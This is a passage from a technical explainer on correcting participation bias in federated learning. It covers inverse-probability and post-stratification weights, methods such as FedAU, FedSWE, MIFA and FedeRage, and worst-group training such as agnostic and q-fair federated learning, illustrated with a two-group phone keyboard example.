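The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted phones that would give an average with the same amount of random error, assuming that every phone's update is equally noisy:

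$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so each of the 24 newer phones can have a weight of 1 and the older phone a weight of 6. The effective sample size is then (24 + 6)² / (24 + 36) = 15, which means the company's 25 updates give the same precision as 15 equally weighted ones.

Weighting may barely help in a single small round. If the server fitted $w$ separately to each round of 25 phones, the unweighted values would scatter around 0.4 and the weighted values around 1.75. The weighted values would vary about four times as much, though, so the typical error would be about 1.6 either way. Averaging 100 rounds would reduce the typical error to 0.3 with weights but leave it at 1.6 without them.

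The weighted values centre on 1.75 instead of 2.0 because about 36% of these small rounds would have no older phone, and the server divides by the total weight it receives. Dividing by the expected total instead would remove this error, but the size of the model's steps would vary from round to round. With thousands of phones in a round, the difference is negligible.

Engineers can also cap the weights. Limiting the ratio to 3 instead of 6 raises the effective sample size from 15 to 22, but leaves the older phones with about 11% of the influence, so some of the bias remains.

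### Phones that never train

If $p_i$ is zero, client $i$ never sends an update, so its contribution to the expected total is $p_i a_i \Delta_i = 0$, however large the weight $a_i$ is.

The company can compensate for missing phones only by giving more weight to similar ones. Suppose a quarter of the older phones have too little memory to train. Raising the weight of the other older phones by a third restores the group's full 20% of the influence. This works if the excluded owners type like the owners of the older phones that do train. If the right value for the excluded owners is 30 instead of 10, the best model for everyone is $w = 3.0$, but the reweighted training still leads to 2.0. The company couldn't detect this error from the participating phones' data.

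### Weighting groups instead of individual phones

Post-stratification applies the same idea to groups, so the company doesn't need to know each phone's probability. It sorts users by characteristics such as phone model and country, and then multiplies every update from group $g$ by

$$\frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the use}}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the training}}$$

In the two-group example, the weights are 0.80/0.96 = 0.83 for newer phones and 0.20/0.04 = 5 for older ones, the same 1-to-6 ratio as before.

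The company needs to know each group's share of the users and its share of the participating phones, and it needs a way to match each participating phone to its group. Usage statistics can often supply the first share without anyone reading what people type. The server could send every phone a table of weights and let the phone scale its own update, so the server wouldn't have to record the phone's group.

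The method also works for data that a company collects centrally. In the earlier example of chatbot ratings, beginners and experts ask the same number of questions, but three-quarters of the ratings come from beginners. Weights of 0.67 for beginners and 2 for experts would make the two groups count equally, if the company could tell which users were experts.

Post-stratification removes bias only if taking part is unrelated to people's data within each group. Weighting by age and gender wasn't enough to correct Facebook's vaccination survey, for example. Using more groups makes this condition more plausible but leaves fewer phones in each. Ten phone models, 20 countries and five Android versions make 1,000 groups, so a round of 6,500 phones would average 6.5 per group, and some groups would have none.

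### Estimating the probabilities from past rounds

A phone can estimate its own participation probability from its history. If it joins each round independently with probability $p$, the average gap between its appearances is $1/p$ rounds, which is also the weight its contributions need. FedAU, the method in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (2023), uses this fact.

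1. Each client counts the rounds since its last appearance.
2. When it takes part again, it adds this gap to its record and starts a new count. If the count reaches a cutoff of $K$ rounds first, the client records a gap of $K$ and starts again.
3. The client's weight is the average of its recorded gaps.
4. The server adds up the weighted updates and divides by the total number of clients.

The cutoff prevents one very long absence from producing an enormous weight, but it also introduces some bias. The expected value of a recorded gap is

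$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

With a cutoff of 50 rounds, older phones in the two-group example would get an average weight of 18.5 instead of 20, and their share of the influence would be 18.7%. A longer cutoff would bring that share closer to 20%. The paper proves that the method converges for the equal-weight objective, even with non-convex losses, if the cutoff grows slowly with the length of training. The proof assumes that each client's probability of participating stays constant.

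The cutoff matters much more when phones rarely train. In the Japanese Gboard run described earlier, the contributing phones took part in an average of about two of 3,000 rounds. If one phone joined each round with probability 1/1,000 and another with probability 1/2,000, the second should get twice the weight. But with a cutoff of 50, their weights would be about 48.8 and 49.4, so FedAU would barely correct for the difference. A cutoff of several thousand rounds would avoid this, but most phones would then have only one or two gaps to estimate an average from.

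### Correcting for correlated participation

FedAU's simplest justification treats each round as a fresh draw, but a phone that has just trained may have to wait before it can train again. Sun and colleagues designed a correction that allows for such waits. The server sends the selected clients the round number along with the model, and each client counts how many rounds it has joined. If $c_i$ is client $i$'s count after $t$ rounds, $B$ the number of clients per round and $N$ the total number of clients, the client multiplies each of its local training steps by

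$$\nu_i = \frac{tB}{N c_i}$$

Each client's weight is the number of rounds it would have joined under equal participation, divided by the number it did join. The server then averages the returned models as usual. After 200 rounds of the two-group example, a typical older phone has taken part 10 times and a typical newer one 60 times, so their weights are 5 and 0.83.

Early estimates of the weights can be far off. An older phone that first takes part in round 60 gets a weight of 15, three times the right value. Sun and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, even though one round's participants affect who can join the next. The correction removes the permanent error that they had shown plain averaging cannot avoid. The remaining bound on the squared size of the gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

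The proof requires every client to have some chance of taking part and the pattern of participation to remain stable. It doesn't cover waits so long that clients train in a fixed order, but in that case they already take part equally.

In the experiments, 100 simulated clients formed 20 groups, and the most available group was about 89 times as likely to be picked as the least available one when both were eligible. On artificial data and handwritten digits, the corrected method reached the same loss as training in which every group was equally likely to be picked, while plain averaging settled at a higher loss. The clients took part far more often than phones do in a large population, so the counts of their participation soon became reliable.

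### Remembering the clients that are absent

A server can reuse old updates from rare clients instead of increasing those clients' weight. *FEDADAVR* (Howlader, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this, MIFA and FedVARP, and proposes a new one.

With MIFA, the server stores the latest update from every client. When some clients return new updates, the server replaces their old ones and averages all the stored updates, so every client that has ever reported counts equally in every round. In the two-group example, newer phones would supply 80% of the stored updates and older phones 20%, but the older phones' updates would be about 20 rounds old on average, compared with about three for newer phones.

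Because updates go out of date, the proofs for MIFA limit how long clients may be absent. According to *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*, the result for non-convex losses requires a fixed maximum absence and a limit on the noise in the gradients. Even random selection violates the limit on absence, because a client always has a small chance of going unselected for longer. MIFA also needs a lot of memory. Storing an update with 1.4 million parameters, the size of Gboard's next-word model, for each of the 8.5 million phones in the Japanese run would take about 48 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

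FedVARP stores the same information but uses it to reduce noise. If $g_i$ is client $i$'s new update, $y_i$ its stored one and $M$ the number of participants, the server computes

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in S_t}(g_i - y_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j$$

The last term averages the stored updates from all clients, and the term before it estimates how much those updates have changed. If the server selects clients at random, the expected result is the average of all clients' current updates. The actual result varies less than FedAvg's because it depends less on which clients take part.

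This guarantee fails if some clients take part more often than others. The correction then relies mostly on how the updates from frequent clients have changed, so it doesn't properly account for changes in the updates from rare clients, whose updates are also the oldest. In Sun and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, with a wait of eight rounds, FedVARP remained clearly biased, while their own method did not.

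Howlader and colleagues combine FedVARP's formula with a server that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. They argue that one fixed step size suits the parameters for common labels but slows learning about rare ones. Storing each number with fewer bits reduces the memory by up to 87.5%, which would bring the 48 terabytes down to about six. The "partial client participation bias" that they say their method removes is the error from using only some clients in each round. Their server selects clients at random and gives them equal weight, so their proof doesn't show that the method corrects for certain groups taking part less often.

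### Availability that changes during training

If a phone's availability changes, averaging its past gaps gives it the wrong weight. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* introduces FedSWE, a method designed to treat clients equally without estimating probabilities.

1. An available client starts from the model it last received and trains as usual.
2. It multiplies its change to the model by the number of rounds since it last took part.
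3. The server averages the resulting models together with $k$ copies of the previous shared model.
4. The server sends the new model only to the clients that have just taken part.

Suppose a phone trains in rounds 3, 4 and 10. FedSWE weights each update by the number of rounds since the phone last trained, so the weights are 3, 1 and 6. They add up to 10, the same total as for a phone that trains in all 10 rounds with a weight of 1 each time. FedAU uses the average gap between training rounds instead of the latest one. FedSWE therefore responds immediately when a phone's availability changes, but its weights vary more. A phone that normally trains every 20 rounds will sometimes return after 60, and FedSWE will then multiply that update by 60.

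The copies of the previous model smooth out such jumps and carry information between groups that never train together. In the paper's example, two clients have best values of 100 and −100, and one trains only in even rounds while the other trains only in odd rounds. Without the extra copies, each client returns to its own earlier model, and the shared model switches between the two values. Adding one copy of the previous model was enough to bring the shared model to the right compromise, 0.

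The paper proves that FedSWE converges for non-convex losses and equally weighted clients. The proof allows a client to be unavailable for a while, as phones are in a daily cycle, but its average availability over every window of a certain length must stay above some minimum. The proof also assumes that clients become available independently from one round to the next. This is unrealistic for phones on overnight chargers, though the researchers report that the method also helped in experiments with correlated participation.

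The guarantee becomes much weaker when clients are rarely available. In the Japanese Gboard run, a typical contributing phone would have had to resume from a model more than a thousand rounds old.

The paper also tests how much changing availability harms FedAvg. In an image task with 100 clients, larger swings in availability reduced accuracy by more than 10%. But the formula used to increase the swings also lowered average availability from about nine clients per round to five, so less training could explain some of the loss. The test doesn't measure participation bias, because all the clients were equally likely to be available at any given time.

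### Giving more weight to high losses

FedeRage, from the 2026 paper by Rahimi and Kalogerias, ignores how often clients take part and gives more weight to data that the model handles badly, because a model often has high losses on groups that were rare in training.

The method adds one number to the model, a loss threshold $\beta$. When a client trains on a small batch of examples, it multiplies the gradient by

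$$(1-\gamma) + \frac{\gamma}{\alpha} \quad \text{if the loss is at least } \beta, \qquad 1-\gamma \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The client also adjusts the threshold so that about a fraction $\alpha$ of batches have losses above it, and the server averages the thresholds along with the models. If engineers set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a batch above the threshold gets a weight of 5.5 and any other batch gets 0.5. The result is a compromise between the average loss and the average of the worst 10% of losses.

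This can improve results for underrepresented users, but it doesn't restore a known mix of users. In the two-group example, those settings lead to $w = 2.2$, close to the best value of 2.0. Rahimi and Kalogerias recommend values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Across those ranges, $w$ varies from about 0.8 to 5. To choose the right settings, the company would have to know how underrepresented the older phones were. High losses can also come from typing errors or text that nobody could predict, and FedeRage gives those more weight too.

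The table compares the accuracy of FedeRage and FedAvg in Rahimi and Kalogerias's image experiments, described earlier. "Unequal" means that the three clients with the rarest types of image seldom took part.

| Images | FedAvg, equal | FedeRage, equal | FedAvg, unequal | FedeRage, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 79.5% | 96.0% | 78.2% | 95.9% |
| Clothing | 75.1% | 84.0% | 61.8% | 84.0% |
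| Small colour photographs | 51.4% | 57.4% | 50.6% | 56.3% |

FedeRage's accuracy hardly fell when availability became unequal. But on the digits and colour photographs, its advantage over FedAvg was almost as large when all clients were equally available, so most of the gain there must have come from handling differences between clients' data. Only the clothing images show a large extra benefit under unequal availability. The paper proves convergence only for convex losses.

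### Errors that participants share

Hospitals may want a model of the same disease but have scanners that distort images in different ways. In *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026) propose giving less weight to clients whose data are more distorted. Their method, CROWD, compares each client's gradient with the average over many rounds. Random noise tends to cancel out, so a persistent disagreement indicates a distortion. The server then weights each client in inverse proportion to the square of its estimated distortion.

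The gain can be large when one client's distortion is much greater than the others'. For example, if the squared distortion is 1 at each of 20 hospitals and 100 at a 21st, equal weights give an expected squared error of 0.27 in the combined gradient. The best weights reduce it to 0.05.

These weights serve a different purpose from inverse-probability weights, and the two can conflict. A method that gives less weight to unusual clients could wrongly treat a person who types "tube" instead of "subway" as a faulty instrument. CROWD is suitable only when one answer is right for everyone.

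Its treatment of participation applies more widely. Kuruzov and colleagues show that random absences do no lasting harm to their estimates if the absences are unrelated to the clients' distortions. If they are related, the clients that report can share an error. Suppose the true value is 50, and the participating hospitals report readings of 51, 53 and 55. Every weighted average of these readings is too high, but comparing them cannot reveal this, because the readings could be the same if the true value were 53 and the hospitals' errors averaged zero. Kuruzov and colleagues therefore describe independent participation as an assumption about the system that no one can check from its data.

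A keyboard company faces the same difficulty if every phone that trains the model differs in the same way from the phones that don't. It then needs outside information, such as usage statistics or test results from the excluded phones.

### Keeping a record of each client

Abdelmoniem and colleagues argued in 2021 that companies were unlikely to deploy many of these corrections widely. They wrote that a federated server should avoid information that identifies users, so it shouldn't keep a record of each client from one round to the next. This objection is much stronger against some methods than others.

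| Method | Extra record | Corrects unequal participation? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Totals for each group | Yes, between groups | Taking part is unrelated to data within each group |
| FedAU | Average gap, kept by the client | Yes | Constant probabilities, long enough cutoff |
| Sun and colleagues | Number of rounds joined, kept by the client | Yes | Stable pattern of participation |
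| MIFA | Every client's last update, kept by the server | Yes | Limited absences |
| FedVARP | Every client's last update, kept by the server | Not reliably | Random selection |
| FedSWE | Last model and round, kept by the client | Yes | Every client is available often enough |
| FedeRage | One threshold, sent with the model | Only indirectly | Underrepresented data have high losses |

MIFA and FedVARP have the most serious problem, because the server has to store an update from each client and record which client sent it. They also don't work with ordinary secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

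Keeping the record on the phone avoids most of this. The phone can scale its own update before sending it, so the server never receives the weight. Systems with waiting periods already require phones to track when they last trained. But a phone can lose its record when its owner reinstalls the app, and an attacker who controls a phone could apply a very large weight to its update.

Privacy protections can also cancel the weights. Systems that use differential privacy usually cap the size of each client's update and then add random noise, to hide whether any one person took part. If the cap is close to the size of an ordinary update, multiplying an older phone's update by 6 has little effect, because the system cuts it back to the cap. The company could instead leave the older phones' updates alone and divide the newer phones' updates by 6, but an average round in the two-group example would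 then contain the equivalent of 500 full updates instead of 2,500. The same amount of noise would be five times as large relative to the average update.

### Weights in large neural networks

Importance weights can lose their effect in a model large enough to fit all of its training data. If the loss on every example is close to zero, the weighted total is also close to zero, whatever positive weights the company chooses. The weights then no longer help to choose between such models, even though some may work much better than others on new data from a rare group.

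Byrd and Lipton tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). In networks trained to classify images and text, weighting changed the results early in training, but this effect faded with further training. Penalising large parameters restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the signals inside a network, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton considered these remedies unsatisfactory because engineers would have to adjust an unrelated setting to get the weighting they wanted.

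Later researchers disagreed about how general the problem is. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues traced it to the usual loss functions for classification, which fall exponentially as a model becomes more confident in a right answer. With a loss that falls more slowly, weights still affected the result even when the model fitted all its training data. But in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved that very large models trained with a broad class of reweighting methods end up close to the model that unweighted training produces. A penalty on large parameters didn't help if it was too small to stop the model from fitting its training data.

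The objection is weaker for a phone keyboard, because no model can predict everyone's next word. Suppose a keyboard has the same number of examples from each user, and 20% of its users follow "let's take the" with "tube" while the rest use "subway". If "tube" users supply only 4% of the training and nothing else distinguishes them, even a very large model will learn to give "tube" a probability of about 4%. Weighting raises this to 20%. Yuan and colleagues' models got nearly all of their training examples right in the photograph tasks but only about a quarter in next-word prediction, so weights are more likely to lose their effect with photographs.

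Recent federated experiments with neural networks have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues' correction worked on a small network for handwritten digits. Kuruzov and colleagues tested CROWD on a two-layer network with 10, 20 and 40 writers. It reduced the excess loss by 5% to 11% compared with equal weights, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On a different type of network, trained on digit scans from eight simulated sites, none of the weighting rules they tried improved on equal weights. These networks were small, and CROWD's weights correct for distorted data, not unequal participation, so neither set of results establishes what inverse-probability weights would do in a large model.

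The risk is probably greater when a company adapts a very large chatbot to a small collection of user ratings, especially if it trains on the same ratings many times. The company could check by training one version with weights and one without, then comparing them on new conversations from each group. If the two perform almost identically, the weights may have had little effect, and collecting more examples from the underrepresented group would be more likely to help.

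## Training for the worst-served groups

Importance weights require a target mix of users, but a company may not know that mix or may expect it to change. In worst-group training, the company instead sets a range of possible mixes and trains the model to do as well as it can on the least favourable one. The company needs to measure each group's loss, but it doesn't need to know how often each phone takes part.

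### Guarding against an unknown mix

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, treated the mix of users as unknown, because a phone's chance of training depends on conditions such as charging. Let $L_k(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on group $k$, $\lambda_k$ the group's share in a possible mix, and $\Lambda$ the set of mixes the company wants to guard against. The objective is

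$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(w)$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst mix for that model. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mix, the worst one consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

The training algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Change $w$ slightly to reduce the loss under the current weights $\lambda$.
2. Raise each group's weight in proportion to its loss.
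3. Move the weights to the nearest mix in $\Lambda$, so that they again add up to 1.

In the two-group example, suppose training starts from the uncorrected model, $w = 0.4$, with weights of 96% for newer phones and 4% for older ones. The loss is 0.16 for newer phones and 92.16 for older ones. With a step size of 0.001, one step raises the older phones' weight to 8.6%, which pulls the next model towards them. This continues until both groups have the same loss, at $w = 5$ with equal weights.

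For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues proved that after $T$ steps the average of the models has a worst-mix loss within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum. They also limited how much worse the model can do on new data from the same groups. The limit depends on what they call skewness:

$$s(\lambda) = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k/m}$$

where $m_k$ of the $m$ training examples come from group $k$. Part of the limit is the error to expect from $m/s(\lambda)$ examples. If older phones supply 4% of the data, 25 examples count as 15 for the true 80/20 mix, which is the effective sample size found earlier for importance weights. For a mix of older phones alone, the 25 examples count as one.

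The guarantee is therefore weak if every phone is its own group. Mohri and colleagues recommended grouping similar clients, for example by native language, or grouping the data by the app people type in. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) also pools clients into larger groups because a single client typically has only a few hundred examples.

### The price of protection

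At $w = 5$, both groups in the example have a loss of 25. This is much better for people with older phones, whose loss was 92.16 with the uncorrected model and 64 with the best model for the average user. But compared with the best model for the average user, the loss for the other 80% of users rises from 4 to 25. The average over all users rises from 16 to 25, which is worse than the uncorrected model's 18.56.

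Training for a narrower range of mixes raises the average loss by less. If the company knows that older phones make up between 10% and 30% of use, the worst mix has 30% of them, and the best model for it is $w = 3$. The losses are then 9 for newer phones and 49 for older ones, with an average of 17. But if the company wrongly assumed that older phones made up at most 10% of use, training would give $w = 1$ and a loss of 81 for older phones. Mohri and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to mixes that the company considers unlikely, instead of ruling them out.

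They compared their method with standard training on three tasks.

| Task and worst-served group | Standard, worst group | Agnostic, worst group | Standard, overall | Agnostic, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income: people with doctorates | 69.6% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Recognising clothing: shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Predicting text: documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 | 68.2 | 80.0 |

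The first two rows show accuracy, and lower perplexity is better. In the clothing task, protecting the worst group did not reduce overall accuracy, although the results for shirts varied by several points between runs. The trade-off was largest in the text task, which combined documents with film dialogue. Perplexity fell by 11% on the documents but rose by 26% on the dialogue. Data from every group was available throughout, so these experiments test the objective but not its effect on phones that are often missing from training.

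### Adjusting the amount of protection

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, considered the min-max objective too rigid. Their alternative, q-fair federated learning, minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{a_k}{q+1}\, L_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where $a_k$ is client $k$'s ordinary weight, such as its share of the data. The effect is to multiply each client's gradient by $L_k(w)^q$. With $q = 0$ this is ordinary training. With $q = 1$, a client with twice the loss has twice the weight, and with a very large $q$ the worst-served client dominates.

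The table applies the method to the two-group example, with older phones still supplying 4% of the updates.

| Objective | Fitted value | Loss, newer phones | Loss, older phones | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0$ | 0.40 | 0.16 | 92.16 | 18.56 |
| $q = 1$ | 2.57 | 6.63 | 55.14 | 16.33 |
| $q = 5$ | 4.28 | 18.34 | 32.69 | 21.21 |
| Worst group only | 5.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

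Setting $q$ to 1 brings the average almost back to its minimum of 16, but only by coincidence, because the method responds to high losses whatever their cause. If older phones already supplied their full 20% of the updates, the same setting would give $w = 3.86$ and raise the average from 16 to 19.5.

Li and colleagues found that the method often helped the worst-served devices without much loss of average accuracy. On data from a network of sensors that detect vehicles, accuracy for the worst-served 10% of devices rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, while average accuracy hardly changed. The gain was smaller on text. When the task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare, accuracy for the worst-served 10% rose from 39.7% to 42.1%. Across their experiments, the variance in accuracy between devices fell by an average of 45%. The chosen values of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so engineers would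 need to try several for each product. The experiments let the server select any device, so they don't show what happens when some devices are rarely available.

### Using fewer rounds

Mohri and colleagues' algorithm updates the group weights after every training step, which would require constant communication with phones. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) lets clients take many local steps in each round and updates the group weights only once per round.

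The server selects clients according to their current weights, so those with high losses train more often. After local training, it averages their finished models as usual. It also averages their models from one randomly chosen step during the round and sends this "snapshot" to a new random sample of clients, which report their losses on it. The server uses those losses to make one large change to the clients' weights. On average, this change equals the total of the small changes the server would have made after each local step, though it is noisier.

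For convex losses and 10,000 local steps, the method needs on the order of 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, but the upper bound on its error is about three times as large, ignoring constant factors.

Deng and colleagues tested the new method with ten devices that each held images of one type of clothing. It reached 50% accuracy on the worst-served device in fewer rounds than either Mohri and colleagues' algorithm or q-fair learning. FedAvg did not reach that level in 300 rounds, although its average accuracy was about the same.

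The selection step is a serious obstacle on phones, because the server can give a phone a high weight but can't make it train while it is off its charger. If badly served users are also the ones whose phones rarely qualify to train, the server will often be unable to select the clients the method needs.

### When badly served users leave

A model's errors can also change who supplies the next round of data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a company regularly retrains a model on its current users' data. Users the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data and the next model serves it even worse.

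Let $N_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users in group $k$ at time $t$, and $b_k$ the number who join each time. If $\nu(L)$ is the fraction of users who stay when their loss is $L$, then

$$N_k^{(t+1)} = N_k^{(t)}\, \nu\!\left(L_k(w^{(t)})\right) + b_k$$

All current users contribute data in this model, so the training and deployment populations match at every step. The loop can therefore occur without participation bias, but unequal participation could start it or speed it up.

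Even two groups that start at the same size can become unequal. In one of the paper's examples, the right value is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, the loss $L$ is the squared error, and the fraction of each group that stays each round is $e^{-L}$. While the groups are equal, the best model is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the model moves towards that group's value, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. The imbalance grows by about 10% each round. Eventually the model settles near the larger group's value, and the other group has a loss of almost 4, so 98% of its members leave each round.

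Whether this happens depends on how much a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses and how strongly people react to those losses. If users rarely leave because of errors, or if one model can serve both groups well whatever their sizes, groups that start out equal can stay that way.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a robust method that doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The company chooses the smallest group share it wants to protect, $\alpha_{\min}$. Training then minimises the highest average loss over all reweightings of the data within a certain distance, which is large enough to include any group of at least that size. In practice, it can minimise

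$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl(\ell(w;z)-\eta,\; 0\bigr)^2\right]$$

where $\ell(w;z)$ is the loss on example $z$. Examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ have no effect, and those above it count by the square of the excess.

The researchers proved that this can stop the spiral under certain conditions. Each group must begin with more than $\alpha_{\min}$ of the users and make up more than $\alpha_{\min}$ of the new ones. The total number of users and how many stay must also be within certain limits, and the robust loss must be low enough to keep sufficient members of each group. Suppose $\alpha_{\min}$ is 10%, a group makes up 20% of new users, and no group keeps more than 90% of its members each period. The group's share will then remain above 10% if at least 80% of its members stay each period. The researchers acknowledge that the condition on the loss is hard to check in practice,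 and no training method can guarantee that a low enough loss is possible.

In a simulation with two equal groups, ordinary training usually began to perform poorly for one of them after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. In another test, robust training still achieved 75% accuracy for a group that made up only 1% of users.

The researchers also tested text prediction with people. They trained ordinary and robust models on five mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They then asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to copy tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the models. The workers rated their satisfaction with the model and said whether they would keep using it.

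The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. This is better evidence than a simulation with invented users, but the departures were still simulated, and the workers copied tweets assigned to them instead of writing in their own dialect.

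### Benefit relative to availability

Behfar and Mortier argue that methods such as q-fair learning compare clients only when they take part, and so overlook differences in how often they can. Their measure, cumulative utility parity, compares each client's total benefit with its opportunities:

$$\tilde{u}_k(T) = \frac{1}{\pi_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_k(t)\, \Delta L_k(t)$$

Here $A_k(t)$ is 1 if the client is available in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\Delta L_k(t)$ is the reduction in its loss in that round, and $\pi_k$ is its long-run availability. Parity means that $\tilde{u}_k$ is the same for every client.

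Dividing each phone's total benefit by its availability separates the server's choices from limits it can't control, but it also leaves out the inequality those limits cause. A phone that is available half the time and gains 10 units of benefit scores 20. So does a phone that is available 5% of the time and gains 1 unit, although its owner received a tenth as much benefit.

The server favours currently available clients that have usually been unavailable or have missed many rounds, to move towards parity. Behfar and Mortier tested this with 100 simulated clients over 50 rounds, using pictures as training data and availability records from the 2020 keyboard trace. They compared it with q-fair learning and with PHP-FL, which reweights clients by their estimated chance of participating.

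| Method | Average accuracy | Relative spread in $\tilde{u}_k$ | Inequality in selection (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-fair learning | 60.1% | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| PHP-FL | 67.7% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| New method | 80.4% | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| New method with estimates for absent clients | 80.4% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The new method made selection much more equal and produced a more accurate model. The last row adds less than it seems to, because the estimates for absent clients affect only the record of benefit, not the model. The 0.28 in the row above is therefore the better figure for comparison.

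Equal selection and parity are also different goals, so a company would have to choose between them. If phones with 50% and 5% availability trained equally often and gained the same amount each time, the score of the phone with 5% availability would be ten times as high. Equal selection is more useful for owners of phones that seldom qualify, since it gives their data the same influence as everyone else's.

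### Noisy data and difficult groups

High loss doesn't always mean that a group has been neglected. Suppose a faulty phone in the two-group example records random text, on which every model has a loss of 100. The worst loss is then 100 for any $w$ from 0 to 10, so all of those models are equally good under the min-max objective, and a single phone has removed the protection for everyone else.

A milder version of this affects groups whose data are hard to predict. In Mohri and colleagues' text task, a model trained only on documents had a perplexity of 84.0 on documents, and one trained only on dialogue had 61.0 on dialogue. A shared model with standard training was 13.0 points worse than this on documents and 1.5 points worse on dialogue. Agnostic training reduced the gap for documents to 2.4 points but widened the gap for dialogue to 17.5. It favoured documents because they had the higher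 perplexity, even after dialogue was losing more from sharing a model.

Hashimoto and colleagues warned that outliers created by an attacker can look just like a minority group, and left open whether one method could both protect minorities and resist outliers. Deng and colleagues' method can include a penalty that limits how far the weights move, which reduces the influence of a client that reports false losses. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) tries to protect minorities and resist outliers together.

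Unreliable clients can also undermine other fairness methods. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) tested an existing weighting method, FedASL, on law school records. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions rose from 0.04 when 20% of clients were unreliable to 0.49 when 60% were. The paper's own method kept the gap at 0.04 in both cases. But Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) note in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that defences that filter out unusual clients can mistake honest clients from under-represented groups for attackers.

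Even measuring the worst result is difficult. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), a study of fairness when clients fine-tune existing language models, reports the tenth percentile as well as the minimum, because the minimum over ten clients varies a lot by chance. It also tests each client's model on other clients' data, because a client with only one type of label could otherwise get a perfect score from a model that always predicts that label.

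### Equal loss and equal service

A model can have the same loss on every client and still serve some people badly, because a client may contain several groups. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, trained models on US census data with 51 clients, one for each state and Puerto Rico. Every client took part in every round.

Average accuracy within states at predicting income was 78.5% with federated training, compared with 73.8% when each state trained its own model. But the gap between men and women grew from 0.146 to 0.198. The gap is the largest difference in how often the model predicted a high income for men and women whose true income category was the same. Pooling all the data in one place gave a gap of 0.177, so federated training itself seems to have added to the gap. For predictions about health coverage and employment, however, federated training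 narrowed the gaps between the sexes and between racial groups.

Worst-group training could address such gaps if the groups were men and women instead of states, but the clients would then have to know each person's sex and report losses for men and women separately. Equal losses may also not mean equal satisfaction. In Hashimoto and colleagues' test, people copying African-American English tweets were more satisfied with the robust models than people copying Standard American English tweets. Comments from the African-American English group suggested that they valued correct predictions of slang more than correct predictions of common words.

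### Clients that never take part

Worst-group training can't protect a group that supplies no data, because the server has no loss from that group to include in the maximum. In an earlier variation of the two-group example, a quarter of the older phones could never train, and the right value for their owners was 30. Worst-group training on the remaining phones would still lead to $w = 5$. The excluded owners' loss would be 625, lower than the 784 under the reweighted model at $w = 2$, but only by luck. If their right value were −10, worst-group training would raise their loss from 144 to 225.

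Mohri and colleagues' theory reflects this limit. For users whose data don't match any mix in $\Lambda$, their guarantee has an extra term equal to the maximum possible loss times the distance between those users' data and the nearest mix. For people whose data have nothing in common with the participants', that term is twice the maximum loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) allows the true mix to differ from each client's share of the data but still assumes the population is a mix of the clients in the system.

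The recent experiments are more encouraging about clients that rarely take part. In Rahimi and Kalogerias's test with clothing images, FedeRage remained accurate for the three clients that seldom took part, while SCAFFOLD was adequate on average but much worse for those three. Behfar and Mortier's results also concern clients with low availability, but their measure divides by availability, so it is undefined for a client that is never available.

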